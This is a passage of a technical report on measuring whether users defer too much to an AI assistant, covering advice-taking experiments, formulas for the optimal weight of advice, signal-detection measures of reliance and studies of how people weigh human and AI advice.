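# Inferring from advice-taking behaviour whether a user defers too much to an AI assistant

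## What over-deference is and how advice-taking is measured

Over-deference to an AI assistant means giving its advice too much weight for how accurate the assistant is compared with the user. The opposite error, under-use, means giving the advice too little weight. Psychologists have long studied how people use each other's advice, mostly on numerical estimates, and they usually find under-use. Since about 2020, researchers in human-computer interaction have run many similar experiments with an AI as the adviser. An assistant might be able to apply the same measures during a conversation to notice when the user defers too much.

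Suppose a user expects a job to take 40 hours, the assistant says 60, and the user settles on 55. The user has moved three quarters of the way toward the assistant's estimate. Whether that is too far depends on how accurate the user and the assistant usually are on jobs of this kind, which these three numbers don't show.

### The judge-advisor experiment

The standard way to study advice-taking is the judge-advisor experiment, in which a person (the judge) gives an initial estimate, receives advice and then gives a final estimate. In *Receiving Other People's Advice*, Yaniv (2004) asked 30 undergraduates fifteen questions about the dates of historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. After answering all fifteen, the students saw each question again with their own answer and an advisor's, and gave a final estimate. In Yaniv's sample question, the student had answered 1905 and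 the advisor 1830. A computer drew each piece of advice at random from 50 estimates that other people had given in an earlier study, so its quality varied as advice from fellow students would. Yaniv never showed the students the correct answers, but he paid them a bonus for each final estimate that was more accurate than average, which gave them a reason to use the advice as well as they could.

The order of events matters. Because the student commits to 1905 before seeing 1830, the experimenter has the student's own view on record and can measure the movement away from it. The usual measure is the weight of advice:

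weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

For the 40-hour job this gives (55 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 15/20 = 0.75. A user who ignores the advice scores 0, one who stops halfway scores 0.5, and one who adopts the assistant's figure scores 1. The formula also works when the advice is lower than the initial estimate. A student who went from 1905 to 1890 after hearing 1830 would score −15/−75, or 0.2. The score is well defined only when the final estimate lies between the initial estimate and the advice, as it did in over 95% of Yaniv's cases. A user who started at 40, heard 60 and settled on 65 would score 1.25, which is hard to interpret as a proportion.

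The procedure needs little change for machine advisers. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, had people judge the proportions of blue and orange in a field of pixels, showed them a bot's estimate on a second scale, and let them answer again. Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, had people judge the direction of moving dots alongside seven artificial advisers, most of them tuned to be better or worse than the participant in a particular respect. They used the same ratio but called it "influence".

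Studies commonly find that people give their own estimate more weight than equally good advice. This is called egocentric discounting, and it is one of the two ideas behind the account of advice-taking in Yaniv and Kleinberger's *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (2000). Zonca and colleagues also found such a bias with artificial advisers, even after telling participants their own accuracy and each adviser's.

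A score of 0.75 is high compared with the typical figure of around 0.3 reported by Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022) in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*. Whether it is too high depends on how accurate the user and the assistant each are, because their accuracy determines the optimal weight, the one that gives the smallest expected error. A veteran project manager who scores 0.75 could be deferring too much, while a beginner with a good assistant and the same score could be deferring too little.

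### Trust and reliance

Asking users how much they trust the assistant would be simpler, but it would measure an attitude, and over-deference is a behaviour. Love and colleagues take their definition of trust from Lee and See, who called it "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is acting on the advice, which an observer can see. The user who plans for 55 hours has relied on the assistant, whether or not they trust it.

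Trusting an assistant makes a user more likely to rely on it, but *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2026), following Lee and See, notes that trust does not necessarily constitute reliance. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) lists other reasons to rely on a system, such as saving time, reducing workload or finding out what the system can do. For example, a sceptical user may copy the assistant's answer to meet a deadline. Users who trust the assistant may still check every line of its answer.

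Experiments disagree on how closely people's reported trust matches their reliance on advice. Love and colleagues cite one study that found a strong relation between what people reported and what they did. They also cite Wiegmann and colleagues, whose participants' estimates of a decision aid's reliability did not match their use of it, and Schmitt and colleagues, who studied people answering comprehension questions with a chatbot's help and found a gap between trust and reliance so large that they named it the "trust reliance paradox". Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI appropriately and concluded that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily reveal this. An assistant that asked "do you trust my estimates?" would learn something, but it could not tell from the answer whether the user defers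 too much.

### Two meanings of relying too much

Researchers use "overreliance" in two senses that are often confused. The more common sense is accepting advice that was wrong. The other is giving advice more weight than it deserved, given what anyone could have known at the time. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, call these outcome-graded and strategy-graded reliance, and they argue for grading the strategy.

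In their clearest example, a person has been right 60% of the time on a task and an AI 99.999% of the time. The person is unsure of an answer and goes with the AI, which turns out to be wrong this time. This counts as overreliance if reliance is graded by outcome, but the person chose well and should choose the same way next time. In this report, over-deference means a faulty strategy, so this person has not over-deferred.

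The two senses also differ in the other direction. Someone who accepts every answer from an assistant less accurate than they are is over-deferring even when the assistant happens to be right, but a count of accepted errors excludes those cases.

Grading the strategy requires estimating how well the person and the AI are likely to perform. Fok and Weld point out that this estimate depends on the information used. A camera's automatic exposure is usually accurate, so on past performance alone a photographer should leave it on. But it tends to err in snow, so experienced photographers override it there. The weight that advice deserves can therefore differ from one question to the next, even with the same user and assistant.

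Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, turn the strategic sense into a formal definition for choices between options. A person's reliance level is the probability of ending up with the AI's answer, given that it differs from the person's own:

γ = Pr(final decision = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ own answer)

They then imagine a rational decision-maker who sees the same case and the same two answers and picks the one with the better expected payoff. A person over-relies if their γ is higher than the rational decision-maker's, and under-relies if it is lower. When the person and the AI give the same answer, γ is undefined because the final decision can't show whose answer the person followed.

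### Measures for choices between options

Weight of advice can only be calculated when answers lie on a scale. For choices such as approving or refusing a loan, experimenters count decisions instead. Three such counts are common in the literature, and each requires something different of the experimenter.

| Measure | What it counts | What the observer must know |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI | Share of all final decisions that match the AI's advice | The advice and the final decision |
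| Switch fraction | Share of initial disagreements in which the user goes over to the AI's answer | The advice, the final decision and the user's initial decision |
| Acceptance of wrong advice | Share of wrong recommendations that the user follows | The advice, the final decision and the right answer |

To illustrate these measures, suppose a user makes 20 yes-or-no decisions, first alone and then with an AI's advice. Her first answers match the AI's on 12 decisions, and 10 of those answers are right. On the other 8, the AI is right 5 times and she is right 3 times. After seeing the advice, she keeps the 12 shared answers and switches to the AI's answer on 5 of the other 8, 3 times to a right answer and twice to a wrong one.

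Her agreement with the AI is 17 out of 20, or 85%, but this overstates her reliance on it because 12 of the 17 matches existed before she saw any advice. Agreement is also a poor measure of how well a person chooses which advice to follow. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right 66.7% of the time and a user who follows it 66.7% of the time. The user's accuracy is 100% if they reject only wrong recommendations and 33.3% if they reject only correct ones.

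Her switch fraction is 5 out of 8, or 62.5%. It excludes the questions where her first answer already matched the AI's. It can be calculated without an answer key, so it doesn't distinguish her three good switches from her two bad ones.

She accepted wrong advice in 4 of 5 cases, or 80%, and many studies would report that figure as her overreliance. But in two of those four cases, she had made the same mistake unaided. Of the 22 studies Raees and Papangelis examined, ten take what they call the traditional view, which counts a shared mistake as overreliance, and another ten follow a scheme by Schemmer and colleagues that excludes it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), which uses that scheme, counts overreliance only where the user was right at first, the AI was wrong and the user changed their decision. By that definition, she over-relied in 2 of the 3 cases where she was right at first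 and the AI was wrong, or 67%. Raees and Papangelis's formula for overreliance divides the same 2 cases by all 8 disagreements, which gives 25%. Because the same behaviour can produce such different figures, comparing studies by their headline figures requires checking the denominators.

It is also unclear from the figures whether she should have deferred less. She finishes with 14 right answers, compared with 13 on her own and 15 for the AI alone. She would have done better by following the AI every time, which suggests she relied on it too little. Yet 4 of her 6 remaining errors come from accepting wrong advice, which suggests she relied on it too much. Guo and colleagues describe this contradiction in published experiments and resolve it by splitting the loss into two parts. One part comes from following the AI too often or too seldom, and the other from following it in the wrong cases,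 which is poor discrimination. If the invented user had made her five switches in the five disagreements where the AI was right, she would have scored 18. Her problem is choosing when to follow the AI, and advice to "rely less" would not fix it.

Real data can show the same pattern. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants corrected the AI's wrong advice only 40.0% of the time, and 37.7% of the time when the advice came with an explanation, a difference easily explained by chance. Yet explanations raised the overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Since people got no better at catching errors, the gain must have come from following the AI more when it was right. According to the paper, the result should not be read as people getting better at telling good advice from bad.

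### What an assistant in a conversation would have to know

Experimenters can count agreement with advice and acceptance of wrong advice without knowing what the user thought at first. But weight of advice, the reliance level γ, switch fraction and the stricter counts of over-reliance all require asking for the user's own answer before showing the advice. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 studies used some such step-by-step procedure. They also note that most of this work deals with classification tasks, where each question has a fixed right answer and the user can only accept or reject the advice.

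Ibrahim and colleagues argue that the judge-advisor set-up requires a clean separation between the user's contribution and the AI's, which ordinary chat blurs. People prompt, read, object and prompt again, and the assistant's wording shapes how they see the problem well before they decide anything. There may be no single piece of advice to accept. If a user is persuaded by the assistant's argument for option A but then picks option B, it is unclear whether they relied on the assistant, and neither agreement nor switch fraction can settle the question. Weight of advice can measure partial reliance, but only when the user's answer is a number.

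For cases where nobody can say which answer was correct, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest defining overreliance as relying on the assistant and then not achieving the desired outcome. This brings back the difficulty that Fok and Weld raised, because a user who follows sound advice and has bad luck would count as overreliant. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) makes the related criticism that outcome-based measures cannot distinguish "active rational reliance" from "passive blind compliance".

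In the example of the 40-hour job, the transcript may contain only one of the three numbers in the formula. A real user would quite likely ask how long the job will take without mentioning their own estimate of 40 hours. The assistant answers 60, and the user writes 55 into a plan that the assistant will never see. A more talkative user might share both numbers, and the assistant could then calculate that the user gave its advice a weight of 0.75. It would still need to know how much weight the advice deserved, which depends on its own record with such jobs and on the user's. To detect over-deference, an assistant needs the user's own view, the user's final decision and the weight its advice deserved, and in ordinary chat it often knows none of them. The question is how much of this it can infer from what people type and do, and whether that is enough to say that a particular user defers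 too much.

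## How much weight an assistant's advice deserves

For numerical advice, the sizes of the user's and the assistant's errors are enough to calculate the optimal weight, provided the two don't tend to make the same mistakes. Bednarik and Schultze (2015) worked out this weight for one judge and one advisor in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*.

### The optimal weight

Suppose the user and the assistant each estimate the length of many jobs in hours. The standard deviation of each party's errors measures the size of a typical error, and its square is the error variance. Bednarik and Schultze assume that neither party overestimates or underestimates on average, that the two sets of errors are independent, and that both are normally distributed.

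If the user gives the advice a weight of w, the final estimate is (1 − w) times the user's own figure plus w times the assistant's. Because the errors are independent, the variance of the final error is

V(w) = (1 − w)²σ_U² + w²σ_A²

where σ_U and σ_A are the standard deviations of the user's and the assistant's errors. As w rises, the user's errors matter less and the assistant's matter more. V is smallest where these two effects balance, at (1 − w)σ_U² = wσ_A². Solving for w gives the optimal weight:

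w* = σ_U² / (σ_U² + σ_A²)

The weight the advice deserves is the user's error variance divided by the sum of the user's and the assistant's error variances. If the user and the assistant are equally accurate, the advice deserves a weight of 0.5. If the user's error variance is three times the assistant's, it deserves 0.75. With normally distributed errors, the weighted average is also the most likely true value.

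The optimal weight on the assistant's advice is below 1 unless the assistant is perfect. A user whose typical error is 30 hours, with an assistant whose typical error is 10, should still give her own estimate a tenth of the weight. But adopting the assistant's figure outright would raise her typical error only slightly, from 9.5 hours to 10.

### When the user and the assistant make the same mistakes

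Independence is a doubtful assumption for an AI assistant. If a project brief leaves out a task, both the user and the assistant will probably guess too low. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, in *The forecast combination puzzle*, give the error variance for this case, which has an extra term for the correlation ρ between the two errors:

V(w) = (1 − w)²σ_U² + w²σ_A² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ_Uσ_A

The optimal weight becomes

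w* = (σ_U² − ρσ_Uσ_A) / (σ_U² + σ_A² − 2ρσ_Uσ_A)

This is an old problem in economics. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, credits Bates and Granger with solving it for pairs of forecasts in 1969.

Combining two estimates helps because their errors partly cancel. Shared errors don't cancel, so they leave less reason to put any weight on the less accurate estimate. Claeskens and colleagues show that the optimal weight on the more accurate estimate exceeds 1 when the correlation between the errors is greater than the smaller standard deviation divided by the larger. Suppose the user's errors have a standard deviation of 15 hours, the assistant's have one of 10, and the correlation is 0.8. The optimal weight on the assistant's estimate is then 1.24, so a user who started at 40 hours and heard 60 should settle on about 65. The best answer is beyond the assistant's because the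 gap between the two figures shows which way the user has erred, and the assistant has probably erred the same way by less.

A shared bias is worse, because no choice of w can correct it. If both parties guess ten hours too low on average, any weighted average of their estimates will be too low by the same amount on average.

### What a wrong weight costs

V is a quadratic function of w, so the cost of missing the optimum has a simple form:

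V(w) − V(w*) = (w − w*)² × (σ_U² + σ_A² − 2ρσ_Uσ_A)

The last bracket is the variance of the gap between the two estimates. Doubling the distance from the optimal weight quadruples the added error, so small deviations hardly matter. The curve is also symmetric around the optimum, so a user who gives advice more than twice its optimal weight would have done better to ignore it.

In the running example, the user expected a job to take 40 hours, heard 60 from the assistant and settled on 55, which puts a weight of 0.75 on the advice. The table gives the loss from using that weight in three invented situations.

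| | Assistant more accurate | Assistant more accurate, shared errors | User more accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's standard deviation | 15 hours | 15 hours | 10 hours |
| Assistant's standard deviation | 10 hours | 10 hours | 15 hours |
| Correlation of errors | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Optimal weight | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.31 |
| Best final estimate | 53.8 hours | 57.1 hours | 46.2 hours |
| Error variance at the optimum | 69.2 | 96.4 | 69.2 |
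| Error variance at 0.75 | 70.3 | 98.4 | 132.8 |
| Increase | 1.6% | 2.1% | 92% |

When the assistant is more accurate and the errors are independent, a weight of 0.75 is slightly too high, but the resulting 1.6% increase in error variance is too small to matter. When the errors are correlated, the same user should have moved further, to 57 hours, but stopping short also adds little error.

When the user is more accurate than the assistant, a weight of 0.75 is plainly over-deference. Her typical error is 11.5 hours, compared with 8.3 at the optimal weight and 10 if she had never asked the assistant, and her error variance is nearly double that at the optimum. An observer who sees only 40, 60 and 55 can't tell these three users apart.

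The calculation also treats overestimates and underestimates of the same size as equally bad. *Forecast combinations* cites work by Elliott and Timmermann showing that optimal weights depend strongly on how much worse it is to err in one direction than the other, and on how skewed the errors are. If running over schedule triggers a penalty and finishing early doesn't, a sensible user will lean towards the higher of two estimates, whoever gave it. This could look like deference when the assistant's estimate is higher and like stubbornness when it is lower.

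### Averaging, choosing and weighting

Few people know their own error variance, so it helps to know how well simpler rules do. Soll and Larrick compared two in their PAR model (2009), which Bednarik and Schultze set out to extend. A judge can average the two estimates, or choose the one that seems better and drop the other. Which rule does better depends on the three things PAR stands for: the *probability* that the judge can tell who is more accurate, the size of the difference in *ability*, and how much *redundant* information the two estimates share.

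Soll and Larrick argue that judges should usually average the two estimates. Choosing one is better when one party is much more accurate and the judge can easily tell which, and a shared bias strengthens the case for choosing. Bednarik and Schultze give a threshold for "much more accurate". When errors are independent and the judge knows who is better, averaging beats choosing as long as the larger error variance is less than three times the smaller. In the table's first case the ratio is 2.25. Averaging gives an error variance of 81, adopting the assistant's figure gives 100, and the optimal weight gives 69.

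In Soll and Larrick's four experiments, judges chose one estimate in close to 50% of cases and averaged the two in about 20%. In the remaining 30% or so they did something in between, which the PAR model leaves out. Bednarik and Schultze found that weighting by perceived accuracy usually beats both choosing and averaging, even when the perception is rather poor. In their example, the judge's error is 50% larger than the advisor's, and weighting still beats averaging if the judge misjudges the ability difference by 50% in either direction. The job example has the same ratio, with an error of 15 hours for the user and 10 for the assistant, so the same misjudgment would mean giving the assistant's estimate a weight of 0.60 or 0.82 instead of 0.69.

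Choosing one estimate is riskier than weighting both, because a judge who picks the wrong one gets no benefit from the other. Choosing beats weighting only when the judge correctly identifies the more accurate source but badly underestimates how much more accurate it is. A user who adopts the assistant's figure outright may therefore be following a crude but defensible rule, particularly if the assistant is far more accurate.

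Forecasters have often found that a plain average of forecasts beats "optimal" weights calculated from past data. Claeskens and colleagues attribute this to noise in the estimated weights. If the noise is unrelated to the forecasts, it increases the combined forecast's error variance by the variance of the weight times the variance of the gap between the two forecasts. More recently, *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) describes optimal-weight forecasts that performed poorly on new data until a correction made them competitive.

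Bednarik and Schultze argue that the danger is much smaller with one judge and one advisor, since there is only one ratio to estimate. The cost formula supports their argument for the job example. Averaging misses the optimal weight by 0.19, so a noisy but unbiased estimate of that weight does better than averaging if its standard deviation is below 0.19. That standard isn't very demanding for someone who has watched both parties work, but an assistant meeting a user for the first time could easily fail it.

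### Choices between options

An approval or a diagnosis can't be moved three quarters of the way towards the advice. For such choices, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, use signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out a signal from noise. Here the "signal" is correct advice. The hit rate, HR, is how often a person follows the AI when the two disagree and the AI is right. The false alarm rate, FAR, is how often the person follows it when they disagree and it is wrong. If the person is right with probability p_H and the AI with probability p_AI, the person's accuracy with advice is

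p_H p_AI + p_H(1 − p_AI)(1 − FAR) + (1 − p_H)p_AI HR

The terms cover cases where the person and the AI were both right, where the person was right and rejected wrong advice, and where the person was wrong and took correct advice. Berger and colleagues assume that people never change an answer the AI agrees with, and that the person's errors are independent of the AI's.

Take a user who is right 70% of the time and an AI that is right 85% of the time. The user follows 80% of right advice and 60% of wrong advice when it conflicts with her own answer. Out of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions:

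- In 595, both are right at the start.
- In 255, only the AI is right. She switches in 204 of them and gets those right.
- In 105, only she is right. She keeps her answer in 42 of them.
- In 45, both are wrong.

She ends up with 841 right answers, or 84.1%. Following the AI every time would have given her 85%.

Like the earlier user who made 20 decisions, she accepts a lot of wrong advice but would still do better by deferring more. The AI is right in 71% of these disagreements, so she needs a fairly good reason to overrule it, and she is not good at telling when it is wrong.

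Signal detection theory measures that sense separately from her general willingness to take advice:

d′ = z(HR) − z(FAR)

c = −½[z(HR) + z(FAR)]

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. d′ measures how well she tells right advice from wrong, and would be 0 if she followed both equally often. Her response bias, c, is negative for people inclined to accept advice and positive for people inclined to reject it. This user has a d′ of 0.59 and a c of −0.55. If her d′ can't be changed, her best policy under this model is to accept about 96% of right advice and 89% of wrong advice. She would then be right 85.3% of the time, compared with 95.5% if she could discriminate perfectly.

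### How people respond to AI advice they disagree with

Berger and colleagues applied the model to ten existing datasets, with 41,809 choices by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin lesions, classifying growths seen in colonoscopies, spotting deepfakes and fake hotel reviews, and predicting whether offenders would be rearrested. The AI was right 77% of the time on average, and it disagreed with people's own answers in about a third of cases.

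Berger and colleagues report that when the AI disagreed with people and was right, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time. When it disagreed and was wrong, they kept their own right answer 80% of the time. At these rates, they got only about half of the disagreements right. They would have got about 62% right if they had always adopted the AI's answer. On average, these people deferred too little, and they were also poor at telling good advice from bad.

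The balance between these two problems varied by task. In the hotel-review data, the AI was right 87% of the time and people 51%, which is close to chance, so accepting more advice would have helped them a lot. For book reviews, people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%, and people's response bias was already close to neutral, so only better discrimination could have helped them much.

The same data give a reason to doubt that people and AI err independently. Berger and colleagues tested a procedure in which a second person, who hasn't seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie when the first person and the AI disagree. The second person was right in 71% of the disagreements where the AI was right, but in only 47% of those where it was wrong, so the cases the AI got wrong were evidently harder for people too.

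Some of these figures are rough estimates, because in four of the ten datasets different people worked with and without advice, and Berger and colleagues had to infer acceptance rates by comparing the groups. Most of the advisers were narrow classifiers. The one chatbot was ChatGPT 3.5, which judged news headlines and scored 52%, counting "unsure" as wrong. We can therefore learn little from the averages about how much people now defer to a capable assistant. The more useful result for judging a user is that reluctance to take advice and difficulty telling good advice from bad are separate problems, and which matters more depends on how accurate the user and the adviser are.

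### Relying the wrong amount and relying in the wrong cases

Guo and colleagues separate the same two problems by what each costs in lost payoff. They compare the person's score with the scores of two imaginary decision-makers:

1. The first is the rational decision-maker from their definition of over-reliance. Her score, R, is the best anyone could expect.
2. A constrained decision-maker is just as well informed but must follow the AI exactly as often as the real person does. She ranks the disagreements by how much better the AI's answer is likely to be, and follows the AI from the top of the list until she has used up her quota. Her score is R^m.

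The gap between R and R^m is the loss from relying on the assistant too much or too little overall. The gap between R^m and the person's actual score is the loss from relying on it in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by how much the rational decision-maker gains over always following either the person or the assistant, whichever is better, so that results from different tasks can be compared.

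Measuring loss in payoffs avoids penalising differences in reliance that don't matter. If the person and the AI are both guessing, every level of reliance does equally badly, so none should be called excessive. The loss formula for numerical advice works the same way, since being 0.06 from the optimum caused almost no loss.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues on law-school admission questions and found that participants followed the AI more often than was optimal, but that this reduced their performance very little. Nearly all of their loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations failed to help because they made people rely too much on the AI. On Guo and colleagues' account, explanations would have helped more if they had shown people where the AI was likely to fail.

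In their reanalysis of the rearrest study by Fogliato and colleagues, people who gave their own answer before seeing the AI's lost less from relying on it too much or too little overall, but slightly more from relying on it in the wrong cases. An assistant would have to ask for the user's view first anyway to measure over-deference. Doing so may therefore bring users' overall reliance closer to the right level without making them better at spotting errors.

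Whether a user counts as deferring too much can still depend on what the rational decision-maker is assumed to know. Guo and colleagues mainly use a generous version that in effect knows the right answer to each case, because each case in the data is unique. They checked their conclusions against a more conservative version. The user who scores 84.1% follows the AI in 74% of the 360 disagreements. She is slightly over-reliant compared with a decision-maker who knew the answers, who would follow it in 255 of them, or 71%. But a decision-maker with only her own weak sense of when the AI is wrong would follow it in 94%, and by that standard she is clearly under-reliant. An assistant deciding whether to tell someone to defer less should use the second standard, because that person can act only on information they have.

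### What the assistant would have to know

To apply any of this during a conversation, an assistant needs to estimate, for the question at hand, how likely its own answer and the user's are to be right, or how far off each may be.

The assistant's estimate of its own accuracy has to be calibrated, meaning that answers it gives with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. An overconfident assistant will fail to detect over-deference to itself. Suppose the user's typical error on a job is 15 hours and the assistant's is 20, but the assistant believes its own is 10. It will calculate an optimal weight of 0.69 for its advice, so a user who gives it a weight of 0.75 will seem to be deferring by about the right amount. The true optimum is 0.36, and the user would do better to ignore the advice than to give it a weight of 0.75.

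The user's accuracy is harder to know. If the assistant's typical error is 10 hours and the user's could be anywhere from 7 to 20, the optimal weight could be anywhere from 0.33 to 0.80. A weight of 0.75 would be far too high if the user's typical error is 7 hours and slightly too low if it is 20. When the user is choosing between answers, an AI that is right 85% of the time is right in 71% of its disagreements with a user who is right 70% of the time. If the user is right 90% of the time, the AI is right in only 39% of their disagreements, and the user should normally keep her own answer.

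An average over past questions may not be enough either. A project manager may know that this client changes the specification every week, which would make her unusually accurate on this job. If she hasn't mentioned the client, the assistant can't take that into account.

If the user's and the assistant's errors are independent and unbiased, and the assistant's error variance is known, the user's accuracy can be estimated from their disagreements alone, without learning the right answers. The variance of the gap between the two estimates equals the sum of the two error variances. If the assistant's error variance is 100 and the gaps have a variance of 325, the user's error variance is 225, which is a typical error of 15 hours.

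This method fails when the user and the assistant make the same errors. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the same user and assistant would produce gaps with a variance of only 175. The assistant would estimate the user's typical error at 8.7 hours and give its own advice a weight of 0.43, when the correct weight is 0.86. Because it would treat agreement caused by shared errors as evidence that the user was accurate, it could conclude that a user who gave its advice slightly too little weight was deferring too much.

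### Questions with no correct answer

The analysis so far assumes that each question has a true value or a right option. Many questions people bring to an assistant have neither, such as whether to take a promotion that means less time with the children. For such questions, error variance is undefined for both the user and the assistant, so there is no optimal weight, and over-deference in the sense used here is also undefined.

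*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) shows why it is difficult to use a user's values as a substitute for the right answer. In the experiment, 121 people completed a standard questionnaire about their values, then saw eight everyday dilemmas with replies from three AI advisors. For each dilemma, the researchers used the questionnaire to work out which of two competing values the person ranked higher and which option that value seemed to favour.

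One dilemma was whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or stay home and prepare a work presentation. For someone who ranked caring for others above achievement, the replies were along these lines:

- One advisor recommended the party because being there would show care for the friend. It matched both the person's supposed decision and their reasons.
- Another recommended the party because keeping the commitment would strengthen the person's reputation. It matched only the decision.
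- The third recommended staying home, because caring for a friend also means not overextending oneself. It matched only the reasons.

When participants said which advisor they would want to ask about a similar decision, they picked the one that shared only their reasons 40% of the time, the one that shared both their reasons and their decision 31% of the time, and the one that shared only their decision 29% of the time. The most popular advisor argued from the person's own values for the option those values seemed to rule out.

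If an assistant used agreement with the user's values as its standard, it would have to decide whether to judge the recommendation or the reasons for it, since one can match the user's values when the other doesn't. It also couldn't treat a change of mind as a warning sign. Someone who leans towards going to a party, asks for advice and stays home may have got the fresh perspective they wanted. Park and colleagues suggest that people may value such alternatives, but they measured which advisor people picked, not whether anyone reconsidered. They also inferred each participant's preferred option from a questionnaire without asking what the participant would do, so the option they treated as the alternative may sometimes have been the one the participant preferred.

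The preference for shared reasons faded when participants considered using the same advisors for new tasks, such as answering a hostile comment or screening job candidates. Their willingness to use any advisor changed more. They turned down all three advisors in 12% of cases when the advisor would only be consulted, 27% when it would draft a message for them to review, and 38% when it would act on their behalf. The consulting and acting figures come from the same six tasks, while the drafting figure comes from different situations. People evidently care how much of a decision they hand over, even when the result can't be scored.

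Most personal decisions involve some questions of fact. One such question is whether a promotion will mean working weekends, and the assistant may know more or less about this than the user. The optimal weight applies to advice on these factual questions, but not to how much the user values a weekend with their children.

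## Experiments on how far people follow advice from people and from AI

People usually give another person's advice a weight below 0.5, which is the right weight when both people are equally accurate and their errors are independent. Many experiments test whether people treat AI advice the same way by showing participants a number labelled as AI advice. Fewer let participants talk to a chatbot as they would outside the laboratory.

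### Advice from other people

Bailey and colleagues pooled 346 measurements of the weight of advice, taken from 129 samples with 17,296 participants in total. The mean weight was 0.39, somewhat above the 0.3 that earlier authors treated as typical. The true mean may be lower, because the published results are lopsided in a way that suggests some studies with low weights went unreported.

People gave more weight to advisers with better credentials. The mean weight was 0.48 when experimenters presented the adviser as a source of high-quality advice, 0.37 when they described the adviser neutrally and 0.32 when they presented the adviser as poor. Bailey and colleagues treat the last two figures as much the same. They suggest that people are more concerned about the risk of bad advice from an average adviser than about the chance of good advice.

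According to the formula for the optimal weight, a weight of 0.32 is right if the adviser's typical error is 46% larger than the person's own, which is plausible for a poor adviser. A weight of 0.48 is right if the adviser's typical error is 4% larger, which is hard to believe of an expert. People therefore probably lose the most accuracy by discounting good advisers. Bailey and colleagues couldn't test this directly, because they could establish the real accuracy of the advice for only 35% of their measurements.

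The weight people gave to advice also depended on the kind of question. When they knew nothing in particular about the adviser, they gave the advice an average weight of 0.35 on questions with a definite answer, such as the number of coins in a jar, and 0.55 on subjective or uncertain ones, such as a stock forecast. So even with human advisers, the average exceeded one half on some questions.

Bailey and colleagues detected no effect of age, gender or cultural individualism on how far people followed advice. They compared whole samples, for example by the share of women in each, and only one of their studies included people over 65. Still, their results give an assistant no reason to expect more deference from women or older users.

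The average weight people gave to advice also varied widely between experiments, and chance differences between samples explain almost none of this variation. The variances that Bailey and colleagues report imply a standard deviation of about 0.16 around the mean of 0.39. An experiment with an average of 0.25 or 0.55 is not unusual, so an assistant has no single normal weight to compare a user with.

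### Why people discount advice

Yaniv and Kleinberger's explanation is that people know the reasons for their own estimate but can only guess at the adviser's. Yaniv and Milyavsky point out in *Using Advice from Multiple Sources to Revise and Improve Judgments* that the two opinions have equal standing to an outsider, but the person deciding can find more support for her own. This would explain why people take more advice on hard questions and on subjects they know little about, where they have few reasons of their own. Bailey and colleagues cite Trouche and colleagues for the opposing view.

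People may also discount advice because they overrate themselves, and a small misjudgement would be enough. When an adviser's typical error is 25% larger than a person's own, the optimal weight on the advice is 0.39. Someone who wrongly believed this of an equally good adviser would therefore discount the advice by the usual amount without making any other mistake. But overrating themselves can't be the whole explanation, because Zonca and colleagues' participants still favoured their own judgement after learning how accurate they and their advisers were.

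A more charitable explanation is that discounting is sensible caution. Jaquiery argues in *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* that people bring habits to the laboratory from a world where some advisers are careless or dishonest and trusting too readily can be harmful. Discounting loses money in an experiment with honest advisers, but it may be a good general policy.

Jaquiery tested part of this idea by asking people to date historical events with help from two advisers. The computer generated both advisers' answers in the same way, but participants were told that one would always give the best advice it could and that the other might sometimes try to mislead them. Participants also rated how honest each piece of advice was. When they rated advice as honest, they gave it a weight of 0.67 if it came from the adviser described as always honest and 0.48 if it came from the other. This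 comparison included only 15 people, though an earlier run of the same design had produced the same result.

The weight of 0.67 shows that people can stop weighting advice below one half when they feel sure of the adviser's good faith, but it was probably still too low. The participants' first answers were off by about 19 years on average, and the advice by about 8. Using these averages in place of the standard deviations in the formula gives an optimal weight of about 0.85.

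Six experiments summarised in the newsletter of a management journal, OBHDP (2024), also support the caution account. Participants gave the same information more weight when it was presented as "advice" than as "opinion", apparently because advice suggested an intention to help.

These accounts all give some reason to expect people to discount an AI assistant's advice less than a person's. A chatbot can explain its reasons at length, which removes much of the difference in access to reasons. Many users believe that it knows more than they do, so they are less likely to discount its advice because they overrate themselves. Caution could increase or decrease discounting, depending on whether users think the assistant is on their side.

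### Near and distant advice

How much weight people give advice also depends on how far it is from their own estimate. In his early experiments, Yaniv divided advice into near, intermediate and far, and found that the weight fell as the distance grew. Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt thought three categories too coarse, so they varied the distance in small steps in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* (2015).

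In the first of six experiments, 27 students estimated the flying distance between pairs of European capitals. After each estimate, they saw advice that a program had generated by raising or lowering their own figure by between 5% and 75%. They were told that the advice came from someone who had ranked 7th out of 100 people on the same task.

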